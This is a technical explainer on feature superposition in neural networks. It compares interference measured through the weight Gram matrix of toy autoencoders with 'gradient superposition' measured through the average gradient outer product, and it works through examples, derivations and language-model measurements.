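# Is superposition a property of weights or of gradients? Feature interference in tied, untied and multilayer networks

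## What superposition is and how a small network shows it in its weights

Superposition means that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer holds the input as a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. A layer with 500 numbers has 500 dimensions, and its activations are a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this space, such as that a patch of an image contains a curve or that a word is plural. If every feature had its own dimension, the layer would have room for 500. Networks can fit in more by letting features share dimensions, but this causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

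Researchers usually look for interference in the weights, the learned numbers that connect one layer to the next, or in the activations those weights produce. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead look for it in the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects each output. In the small network that most of the theory starts from, the two approaches examine nearly the same numbers. It is less clear whether they do in larger networks.

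### Features as directions

Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model, gave the best-known evidence that features are directions. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on this picture. Each feature i has a direction W_i in activation space, and when several features are present with strengths x_1, x_2, ..., the layer holds the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + ... Only the step from features to activations has to be linear; the features themselves may be complicated functions of the pixels or words. Elhage and colleagues leave open exactly what counts as a feature, but their working definition is a property that would reliably have its own neuron (one of the layer's numbers)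 in a large enough network.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Nearly perpendicular directions are often good enough for representing features, because many features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. Most places in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. If two overlapping features seldom occur together, and the next step of the computation filters out faint traces, the overlap does little harm. A related result holds in compressed sensing, where squeezing a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but one can often recover the original if one knows that most of its entries are zero.

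Superposition became popular as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but superposition and polysemanticity are different. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so each neuron carries one feature. If the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Rotation changes which features each neuron responds to but not the inner products between feature directions, so a measure of superposition has to use the inner products.

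That distinction has mattered more since the autumn of 2026, when several researchers questioned the old explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that the muddled neurons of InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the standard examples, came from flaws in its architecture and weak tools, not from superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a partial rebuttal, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.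 All of this evidence is about neurons, and it bears on how much superposition large networks contain, not on how interference works where feature directions do overlap.

### The toy autoencoder

Nobody has the full list of features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built a small network whose features they chose themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network is an autoencoder, which means it learns to reproduce its own input. It compresses x into a hidden layer of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs x from that layer.

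The encoder is a matrix W with m rows and n columns, and it produces the hidden vector h = Wx. The decoder multiplies h by the transpose W^T, adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each output, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The whole network is

f(x) = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and f(x), weighting each feature's error by an importance I_i that the experimenters set.

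Apart from the bias and the ReLU, the input reaches the output only through the matrix H = W^T W, the weight Gram matrix, which has one row and one column for every feature. Its entry H_ij is the inner product of the columns W_i and W_j, in other words the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Writing out a single output gives

f_i(x) = ReLU( H_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij x_j + b_i ).

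The wanted term, H_ii x_i, is the feature scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, which is what the other features add to output i because their directions overlap with W_i. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) splits the output into the same parts. If all the directions were at right angles, every H_ij with i ≠ j would be zero, and so would the sum. With more than m directions of nonzero length in m dimensions, some of these entries must be nonzero.

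The smallest example has two features and one hidden dimension. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions along a line, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call antipodal. H then has 1 on its diagonal and −1 off it. The input (1, 0) gives h = 1 and, before the ReLU, the outputs 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the network returns (1, 0), which matches the input. The network also reproduces (0, 1). But when both features are on, they cancel, so the input (1, 1) gives h = 0 and the network returns (0, 0).

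In this network, "superposition in the weights" and "superposition in the representation" mean the same thing. When only feature j is active, at strength 1, the hidden vector is h = W_j, so each column of W is the activation vector that its feature produces. Comparing the columns of W therefore gives the same H as comparing the recorded activations of individual features. This holds because each input to the network is already a feature. In a network that takes pixels or words as input, the features arise inside the network, and the columns of its weight matrices need not match any of them.

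### Why the overlap can be worth its cost

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to write the loss, up to constants, as

Σ_i I_i (1 − H_ii)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j H_ij².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, because H_ii is near 1 for a feature it represents and near 0 for one it drops. The second sum penalizes every overlap, positive or negative. In a linear network, this penalty is always at least as large as the gain from representing an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

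Now put the ReLU back, and suppose that exactly one feature is on, at strength 1. Added up over the choice of that feature, the loss becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(H_ii + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(H_ij + b_j)².

Every output j other than the active one should be zero. If the bias is zero and H_ij is negative, the ReLU makes that output exactly zero, so the overlap causes no error. If H_ij is positive, output j is positive even though feature j is absent. The trained toy networks therefore tend to have negative overlaps where possible. A negative bias also zeroes the output for small positive overlaps, because H_ij + b_j is then below zero, but it lowers the output of a feature that is present.

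Negative overlap causes no error unless the two features occur together. When both are on, each subtracts from the other and the ReLU cannot restore what is lost, as with the input (1, 1). This is rare when features are sparse. If each of five independent features is on 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 2% contain two or more. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for the antipodal pair when each feature is either off or on at strength 1, with probability p of being on. Errors occur only when both features are on, so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the single dimension to one feature and ignoring the other produces an error of p. The antipodal arrangement is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its error is a tenth as large. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best linear read-out from the same hidden number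 accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed how the trade-off changes with sparsity by training the autoencoder, with two hidden dimensions, on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

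The pentagon contains positive overlaps. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so with directions of length 1, a fully active feature leaks 0.31 into each neighbour. A bias can remove this leak if the directions are lengthened until H_ii = 1.45 and every bias is set to −0.45. Each neighbour then receives 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which is zero, and the feature itself comes out at 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. However, a feature at strength 0.5 comes out at about 0.28, so this correction distorts weaker signals. The trained pentagons instead have a slight negative bias, with the lengths of the directions adjusted to compensate.

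The benefit does not require a ReLU. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a version of it for a network of the same form that has no bias, takes inputs of both signs, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as t³. A cube shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so it also filters out weak interference. If the network has m hidden dimensions and each feature is on with probability p, orthogonal features can reduce the loss by order pm, and a linear network can do no better. Overlapping features can reduce it by order pm³, which is m² times as much, when the network uses the cube, there are at least m³ features, and p is no larger than about 1/m³. The theorem covers features that are equally important and occur independently.

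### Reading superposition off the matrix

H contains every overlap between features, so it shows how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues call this the feature's dimensionality, which in terms of H is H_ii² / Σ_j H_ij². It equals 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and falls as the feature overlaps more with them. The table gives the values for some arrangements they found in trained networks, with every direction set to length 1.

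| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps H_ij between different features | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

Every arrangement of more features than dimensions has some interference. Shi and colleagues show that for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions the bound is 7.5, and the regular pentagon meets it. A good arrangement can spread the overlap evenly or, with a ReLU, make much of it negative, but it cannot bring the sum of squares below this bound.

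H measures how much features would interfere if they occurred together, but not whether they do. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an "effective interference" that also accounts for which features are active on the same inputs. Two features that never occur together have an effective interference of zero, whatever the angle between them. Effective interference is proportional to geometric overlap if the average product of two features' strengths is the same for every pair, which is seldom true of real data.

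Interference can even help when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders of the same kind on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together in these passages, so a positive overlap lets the presence of one word help reconstruct the other. The effect was strongest when the hidden layer was very small or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Because overlap alone is neither good nor bad, their definition of superposition requires both that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to within a fixed tolerance.

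### Tied weights, untied weights and gradients

The toy autoencoder's weights are tied, meaning that W writes the features into the hidden layer and its transpose reads them out. Elhage and colleagues chose this design partly because it makes clear which hidden direction belongs to each feature. If the decoder has its own matrix U, trained separately, the weights are untied and the network becomes f(x) = ReLU(UWx + b). Interference at output i then depends on the entries of UW, that is, on how much the direction that reads feature i overlaps with the directions that write the others. H still describes how the features are arranged in the hidden layer, but it no longer determines the output, because the network can write a feature along one direction and read it along another.

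"Gradient" also has two uses. In accounts of training, it usually means the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to adjust them. In the debate about superposition, it means the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, with the weights held fixed. This derivative measures how much output i changes when input j changes slightly. In the toy autoencoder, it equals H_ij when output i is positive, and 0 when the ReLU sets output i to 0. The overlap between two feature directions is therefore also the sensitivity of one feature's output to the other feature while that output is positive.

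In the first version of their paper, which appeared in May 2026 as *Law of Neural Interaction*, Sun and colleagues proposed that classical superposition in weight space can be reinterpreted as a phenomenon of gradient space, and that in this form it extends to untied and deep networks. They call this "gradient superposition" and measure it with the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records how much pairs of inputs affect the same outputs. In the version they had heavily revised by October, they describe the size of that matrix as a measure of how the network responds and explicitly say that it is not a count of meaningful features.

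The proposal addresses a practical difficulty, which is that the toy matrix W^T W has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A language model has many layers, its inputs are tokens rather than features, and its later layers need not be transposes of earlier ones. To study superposition there in terms of features, researchers must first estimate the features, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active units at a time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, uses the activity of these units to calculate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and defines superposition as occurring when that number exceeds the layer's actual width. The result therefore depends on how well the sparse autoencoder estimates the features.

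Input gradients can be computed without a list of features. The method works for networks of any depth, with tied or untied weights, once one has decided how to treat discrete tokens as continuous inputs. The gradients directly measure overlap between inputs, which in the toy autoencoder is also overlap between features because the inputs are the features. In a language model, using input overlap as evidence of feature overlap requires a separate argument.

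## How interference is measured from input gradients

For a trained network with D inputs and K outputs, the Jacobian J is the K × D matrix whose entry in row k and column i is the derivative of output k with respect to input i. Column i therefore gives the direction in which the outputs move when input i rises slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Gradient measures of superposition compare these columns, much as weight measures compare the columns of W.

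### Building the matrix

A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the construction:

f_1(x) = 2x_1 + x_2

f_2(x) = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

The ReLU is on only when x_2 is larger than x_1, so the Jacobian depends on the input. When the ReLU is on, the column for x_1 is (2, −1) and the column for x_2 is (1, 1). When it is off, the second output does not change with x_1 or x_2, and the columns are (2, 0) and (1, 0).

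The product J^T J contains the inner product of every pair of columns. With semicolons separating the rows, it is [5, 1; 1, 2] when the ReLU is on and [4, 2; 2, 1] when it is off. If half of the data falls on each side, the average is

G = [4.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5].

For any network, G = E[J^T J], where E stands for the average over the data. This is the average gradient outer product.

The diagonal entry for x_1 is 4.5, so raising x_1 by a small ε moves the outputs by a squared distance of 4.5ε² on average. The off-diagonal entry of 1.5 measures how much the two inputs push the outputs in the same direction. Changing each input on its own gives squared movements of 4.5ε² and 1.5ε², which add up to 6ε². Raising both together gives 9ε², because the pushes partly reinforce each other, and raising one while lowering the other gives 3ε². If the off-diagonal entry were zero, both combined movements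 would be 6ε².

Two inputs can overlap even when their off-diagonal entry is zero, because the entry is an average of signed numbers, which can cancel. For example, if the inner product of their columns is 1 on half the data and −1 on the other half, the entry is zero even though the two inputs affect the same outputs every time.

The entries of G also describe hypothetical changes, whether or not those combinations of inputs occur in the data. In a purely linear network, J is the same at every input, so G is the same whatever the data, and two inputs that are never active together can still have a large entry. By contrast, the effective interference in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* is zero for features that never occur together.

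A smaller problem is that a ReLU has no derivative at the point where it switches on. Software usually takes the derivative there to be zero. Sun and colleagues use ReLU(x) on data where x is always exactly 0 to show how this can mislead. G is zero, even though half of all small changes to x would change the output. The same problem can occur in a toy network with sparse inputs, which are mostly zeros.

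Before this debate, statisticians used the single-output form of G to find which input directions matter for a prediction. If the output never changes along some direction, multiplying that direction by G gives zero. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (Trivedi and Wang, 2020) extended the method to classifiers with many outputs. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) then used it to study what neural networks learn.

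In one example, they trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right on 90.79% of the test images. The diagonal of G, drawn as an image with one entry for each pixel, showed that the network was relying on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%.

### Two definitions of gradient superposition

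In the May 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues said that gradient superposition exists when G is not diagonal, meaning that at least two inputs move the outputs in overlapping directions on average. They measured its size by the off-diagonal energy, which is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, and the off-diagonal ratio, which is that energy divided by the sum of all squared entries. In the example, the energy is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 and the sum of all squared entries is 27, so the ratio is 1/6. They regarded the ratio as the better guide to how a network organizes its capacity, because the energy also grows with the network's overall sensitivity.

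By October the definition of gradient superposition had changed to include both the strength of the network's response and the sharing of directions. It is now measured by the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, F, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, F is √27, or about 5.2. Because F includes the diagonal, it can be large even when the network's inputs don't overlap.

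What F does contain is easier to see from the eigenvalues of G. The matrix has D perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λ of each one is the average squared output movement per unit of squared step along it. The example has eigenvalues of about 5.12 and 0.88. Their sum is the trace τ, which also equals the sum of the diagonal entries and measures total sensitivity. The sum of their squares is F². The effective rank combines the two:

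r = τ² / F².

The ratio r equals 1 when all the sensitivity lies along one direction and D when every direction is equally sensitive. In the example it is 36/27, or 1.33. Rearranging the formula gives F = τ/√r, so F rises when the network becomes more sensitive overall or when the same total sensitivity is concentrated in fewer directions. F alone does not show which has happened.

F also depends on whether different examples share the same sensitive directions, because the averaging comes before the norm. One network with two inputs and one output might have the Jacobian (1, 0) on every example, while another of the same shape has (1, 0) on half of them and (0, 1) on the rest. Both have a trace of 1 and the same norm on any single example, but F is 1 for the first network and 0.71 for the second.

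Sun and colleagues give a more direct reason for using F alongside the trace. Choose a random direction z, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution, and nudge every example along it. To a first approximation, the average squared movement of the outputs, per unit of squared step, is

A(z) = z^T G z = Σ_i λ_i ξ_i²,

where ξ_i is the component of z along the i-th eigenvector. Each ξ_i is again a standard normal number, so ξ_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. A(z) therefore has mean τ and variance 2F². In the example, the average response is 6 and its variance is 54. The trace gives the typical response to a random nudge, and F gives how much the response varies from one nudge to the next. The calculation requires the same z for every example, since drawing a new one each time would measure a different variance.

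Part of this variation comes from the nudges themselves, which differ in length as well as direction. If G is the identity matrix, the network is equally sensitive in every direction, but A(z) still has a variance of 2D because some nudges are longer than others. For nudges of length 1, Sun and colleagues derive a variance of

2(F² − τ²/D) / (D(D + 2)),

which is zero in this case, as it should be. The part that reflects uneven sensitivity is thus F² − τ²/D, not F² itself.

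### Rotating the inputs

The first definition has a problem because it depends on the axes used to describe the inputs. If x = Vx′, where V is a rotation, the network still computes the same function of the same data, but its Jacobian with respect to x′ is JV, and G becomes V^T G V. Because G is symmetric, we can always choose its eigenvectors as the new axes, which makes this matrix diagonal. So for any network, some rotation removes gradient superposition under the first definition without changing the function the network computes.

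Other rotations increase the ratio. The two diagonal entries in the example add up to 6 under any rotation, and a suitable rotation makes both 3. Their squares then add up to 18, which leaves an off-diagonal energy of 27 − 18 = 9 and doubles the ratio to 1/3.

The general version of this calculation, worked out here from the definitions and not taken from a paper, gives a simple formula. If all D diagonal entries are equal, each is τ/D and their squares add up to τ²/D. The off-diagonal energy is whatever remains of F²:

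off-diagonal energy = F² − τ²/D

off-diagonal ratio = 1 − τ²/(D F²) = 1 − r/D.

For a fixed trace, the sum of the squared diagonal entries is smallest when they are all equal, so a rotation that makes them equal gives the highest possible ratio. A given network's ratio can be anything from 0 to 1 − r/D, depending on the axes. The maximum energy also sets the variance for nudges of length 1, so it measures how unevenly the network responds to different directions, which depends on the function and not on the axes.

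The table shows how each measure changes in the two-input example when the inputs are rotated or the outputs are doubled.

| Measure | Original | Inputs rotated to the eigenvectors | Inputs rotated to equalize the diagonal | Outputs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal energy | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 72 |
| Off-diagonal ratio | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Trace τ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Norm F | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 20.8 |
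| Effective rank r | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The formula also gives a ratio near 1 for any network with a low effective rank and an even diagonal, whatever its features are. A network that adds up 1,000 inputs has an effective rank of 1 and a ratio of 0.999, though it needs to represent only the total. The toy autoencoders of Sun and colleagues have 1,000 inputs and two hidden dimensions. Their effective ranks averaged between about 1.2 and 2, which puts the ratio at 0.998 or higher if the diagonal is even. In seven language models with 15 million parameters each, Sun and colleagues found effective ranks between 12 and 66 among 65,536 input dimensions, so an even diagonal would put all seven ratios above 0.998. The ratio can be lower if a few inputs matter much more than the rest, but then it mostly reflects that inequality.

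F depends only on the eigenvalues, so rotation does not change it, but rescaling the inputs does. If x_1 in the example is recorded in units half as large, its values double, the derivatives with respect to it halve, and F falls from 5.2 to about 2.2. Comparing F between networks therefore requires the same inputs in the same units.

### Inputs are not always features

Rotation is arguably an unfair test, because the original axes may be meaningful. In the toy autoencoder they are, since each input is a feature by construction and a rotation would replace the features with arbitrary mixtures of them. An off-diagonal entry of G therefore describes a pair of features, and it doesn't matter that the entry would vanish in other coordinates.

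Pixels and tokens also have natural axes, but these are not features. Suppose an image has two pixels, p_1 and p_2, and the network represents two features, the sum A = (p_1 + p_2)/√2 and the contrast B = (p_1 − p_2)/√2. Its outputs are 2A and B, so the features do not interfere. In feature coordinates G is [4, 0; 0, 1]. In pixel coordinates it is [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5], and the off-diagonal ratio is 0.26. By the first definition, the network has superposition when in fact it has none. The definition can also miss interference that is present. If the outputs are 2p_1 and p_2, G is diagonal in pixel coordinates, but A and B overlap in feature coordinates.

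The off-diagonal ratio thus depends on the choice of axes, as polysemanticity does in the rotated plane of Shi and colleagues.

The eigenvectors of G also cannot be used as the features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues display the top eigenvector as a picture of what a network has learned to look for, which works well for finding the most influential pattern. But G has only D eigenvectors, and they are perpendicular. If they were the features, there would never be more features than dimensions, and the off-diagonal entry of G between any two features would always be zero.

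Measuring feature interference with gradients requires knowing the feature directions. Suppose the activation of a layer with m dimensions is the sum z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2 + ..., where e_i is the direction of feature i and z_i is its strength. By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to z_i is the inner product of e_i with the gradient at that layer. If G_h is the average gradient outer product at the layer and the columns of the matrix E_f are the feature directions, then G_h in feature coordinates is E_f^T G_h E_f.

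The first definition makes much more sense in these coordinates. The new matrix has a row for every feature, but its rank cannot exceed m. A diagonal matrix with more than m positive entries would have a rank above m. So if the outputs respond to more features than the layer has dimensions, some off-diagonal entries must be nonzero. The converse does not hold, because a network may also combine two features when that helps with its task.

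*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) builds a matrix of this kind for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, an open language model. The method groups one layer's activations into clusters of similar contexts and learns a separate dictionary of feature directions for each cluster. It then takes the gradient of the model's prediction error at that layer, converts it to dictionary coordinates, and averages the outer products of the resulting vectors. Because the error is a single number, the matrix describes which features affect the error together, not which ones change the same outputs.

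Javidnia next divides each off-diagonal entry by the square root of the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries, adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. In the two-input example, without the constant, this turns 1.5 into 1.5/√(4.5 × 1.5), or 0.58, and the result stays the same if the units of x_1 change. The absolute value of each normalized entry then weights the squared cosine between the two feature directions. A pair counts as interfering only if its directions overlap and the error is sensitive to both features jointly, so the measure combines the geometry of the representation with the gradients. However, it depends on the learned dictionaries, and the main attraction of raw input gradients was that they avoided this dependence.

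### Measuring F in a language model

Sun and colleagues use raw inputs. Their language models read text as bytes, with 256 possible values at each of 256 positions. Bytes are discrete, so the model's output can't be differentiated with respect to them directly. Sun and colleagues therefore represent each position as a list of 256 numbers, with a 1 for the byte that is present and 0 everywhere else, and let the numbers vary continuously. The model multiplies this list by its table of byte embeddings and adds a vector for the position. Every model has 256 × 256 = 65,536 inputs, however wide its layers are, so models of different shapes can be compared.

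The extension to continuous inputs is partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every byte's embedding and subtracting it from every position's vector leaves the activations for every real text unchanged, because each position holds exactly one byte. But it changes the derivatives for nudges that alter the sum of the 256 numbers at a position, so two models that agree on every text can have different values of F. To check how much this matters, Sun and colleagues excluded such nudges in the seven models with 15 million parameters. F fell by up to 25.6%, and the model with the lowest F changed from the 32-layer one to the 24-layer one. Excluding these nudges removes this ambiguity, but the result still depends on treating bytes as continuous quantities.

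Multiplying every output by c multiplies G and F by c², so the scale of the outputs also needs a convention. A language model's outputs are logits, scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. A model with larger logits has a larger F even if it ranks the possible next tokens in the same way. Adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from the logits at the last position and divide by their typical size, which they hold constant while differentiating. That size was between 5.2 and 5.6 in the seven models, so F computed from the unscaled logits is about 27 to 31 times as large.

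This normalization can also remove useful information. If a model's logits are wrong and all grow by the same factor, the prediction error can rise while the normalized F stays constant. Sun and colleagues therefore report F both with and without normalization.

With 65,536 inputs, G has more than four billion entries, but F can be estimated without computing them, using only the product of G with a vector z. This product takes two standard operations per example. A Jacobian-vector product gives Jz, which is how the outputs change when the input moves along z. A vector-Jacobian product, the operation used in backpropagation, then multiplies Jz by J^T. Averaging J^T J z over the examples gives Gz.

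If each entry of z is randomly +1 or −1, the expected squared length of Gz is F². In the two-input example, z = (1, 1) gives Gz = (6, 3), with a squared length of 45, and z = (1, −1) gives Gz = (3, 0), with a squared length of 9. The other two choices of signs give the same lengths, so the average is 27, which is F². As with the Gaussian nudges, every example must use the same z, and the averaging over examples must come before the squaring.

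Trivedi and Wang were studying an unknown function from data and could not differentiate it, so they estimated its gradients by moving each input slightly up and down and comparing the results. This takes two evaluations per input, which would be 131,072 per example for one of these language models. Sun and colleagues instead used 96 random vectors on each of 96 examples.

They also checked whether the gradients accurately describe how the outputs change when the inputs move. In the seven models, they nudged the inputs along 64 random Gaussian directions and measured the change in the outputs. At the largest step tested, the squared change differed from the prediction by at most 0.054%. The variation among the 64 responses also gave a second, less precise estimate of F. For the 48-layer model, this estimate was 197, with a 95% interval of 137 to 248, compared with 163 from the original method.

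The number of examples was a larger source of error than the number of random vectors. In the two models tested, doubling the vectors changed F by less than 0.2%, but doubling the examples lowered it by 20.6% in the 24-layer model and by 14.1% in the 32-layer model. Small samples overestimate F because the peculiarities of individual examples add to the squared entries, and there are too few examples for them to average out. With 96 examples, F was 132 for the 24-layer model and 127 for the 32-layer model, but with 192 examples the order reversed, to 105 and 109. The gap between these two models is small compared with the differences across the full set of seven, where F ranged from 127 to 1,403.

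## When the two measures agree: networks with tied weights

In the toy autoencoder, where each input is a feature, we can compare the entries of G directly with those of H. With tied weights, both matrices depend on W, and the ReLU adds only a dependence on how often each output is on.

### The network without its ReLU

Without the ReLU the network is f(x) = Hx + b, and its Jacobian is H at every input. Because H is symmetric,

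G = J^T J = H².

H has no negative eigenvalues, so it is the square root of G, and either matrix determines the other. They have the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λ of H corresponds to an eigenvalue λ² of G. All of this holds for any W, trained or random. The neural feature ansatz, the conjecture that training produces a power relation of this kind in other networks, therefore follows here from algebra alone.

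The individual entries can still differ. Written out, an off-diagonal entry of G is

G_ij = H_ij (H_ii + H_jj) + Σ_{k≠i,j} H_ik H_kj.

The first term is the direct overlap between the two features, multiplied by a positive number. The sum covers the other outputs that both features reach.

Take three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Then

H = [1, 0, 0.71; 0, 1, 0.71; 0.71, 0.71, 1]

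G = [1.5, 0.5, 1.41; 0.5, 1.5, 1.41; 1.41, 1.41, 2].

Features 1 and 2 are at right angles, so H_12 = 0 and neither affects the other's output. But G_12 = 0.5, because both leak into output 3. Turning on either feature alone moves the outputs by a squared distance of 1.5. Turning on both moves them by a squared distance of 4, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate movements. The extra 1 comes entirely from output 3, where two leaks of 0.71 add up to 1.41. If interference means the effect of one feature on another's output, features 1 and 2 don't interfere, and G_12 is nonzero only because their effects on output 3 compound.

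H_12 can also be nonzero when G_12 is zero. If the first two directions move until they are 101.5 degrees apart, with the third still halfway between them, H_12 is −0.2. The direct term in G_12 is then −0.4 and the shared leak is 0.4, so G_12 is zero.

In the regular pentagon, the two matrices agree up to a constant factor, with G = 2.5H. Each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two, so each diagonal entry of G is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5. The off-diagonal entries of G are 0.77 and −2.02, which are also 2.5 times the corresponding entries of H.

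The two examples differ because of the eigenvalues of H. If G = cH, every eigenvalue λ of H satisfies λ² = cλ, so each one is either 0 or c. G is therefore proportional to H exactly when the nonzero eigenvalues of H are all equal. The pentagon's nonzero eigenvalues are both 2.5, while those of the three-feature example are 2 and 1.

Mathematicians call a set of directions with this property a tight frame. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a tight frame by the condition WW^T = cI, which means that the directions cover every part of the hidden space equally. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, c = n/m, which follows from a more general formula in *Connections Between Frames with Rational Eigensteps and Semistandard Young Tableaux* (2025). In a tight frame, the off-diagonal ratio is the same from H and from G because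 c cancels. For the pentagon, it is 0.6 either way. In the three-feature example, which is not a tight frame, it is 0.4 from H and 0.5 from G.

### How close trained toy networks come

Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's dimensionality as H_ii² / Σ_j H_ij². The denominator is the i-th diagonal entry of H², as Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Superposition*. In the linear network that entry is G_ii, so dimensionality is the squared response of a feature's own output to that feature, divided by the sum of all the outputs' squared responses to it.

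The features' dimensionalities sum to at most m, the number of hidden dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum equals m, the features divide into groups at right angles to one another, and each group is a tight frame with its own constant. G then equals that constant times H within each group, and both matrices are zero between groups.

Their illustration arranges rock, paper and scissors in a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails as an opposite pair along a third axis. The constants are 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the pair. The overlap between rock and paper is −0.5 in H and −0.75 in G, and the overlap between heads and tails is −1 in H and −2 in G. The entries of H and G have the same signs and are zero in the same places, although the matrices as a whole aren't proportional. In the earlier three-feature example, the dimensionalities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add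 up to 1.83 instead of 2, and the zeros of H and G don't match.

To test whether training leads networks to use the full hidden space, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, varying the hidden layer from 16 to 512 dimensions and the sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread across several groups. H and H² should therefore largely agree about which features overlap in these networks, though Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed this only in toy models.

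### Adding the ReLU

With the ReLU back in place, the network is f(x) = ReLU(Hx + b). For a given input x, let D_x be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each output that is on and a 0 for each output that is off. The Jacobian is D_x H, since an output that is off does not respond to small changes. Multiplying D_x by itself leaves it unchanged, so J^T J = H D_x H, and averaging over the data gives the formula in the October version of Sun and colleagues' paper:

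G = H E[D_x] H

G_ij = Σ_k q_k H_ik H_kj,

where q_k is the fraction of the data on which output k is on. If that fraction is the same number q for every output, G is simply qH². A pentagon of five equally common and equally important features therefore still has G proportional to H.

If some outputs are on more often than others, G can change while the weights stay fixed. Suppose three features form a triangle, with overlaps of −1/2 and no bias, and exactly one of them is on at a time. The ReLU then turns off the other two outputs, the network reproduces every input exactly, and q_k is the frequency of feature k. The formula gives

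G_12 = −(q_1 + q_2)/2 + q_3/4.

G_12 is −0.25 if the features are equally common, and zero if feature 3 is on for two thirds of the inputs and the others for one sixth each. H_12 is −0.5 in both cases, so whether the matrices agree depends on the data as well as on the arrangement of the features.

### Potential and realised interference

The triangle network makes no errors on these inputs, even though every pair of features overlaps in H. The antipodal pair is a simpler example of what this overlap means. Here H = [1, −1; −1, 1], there is no bias, and one feature is on at a time.

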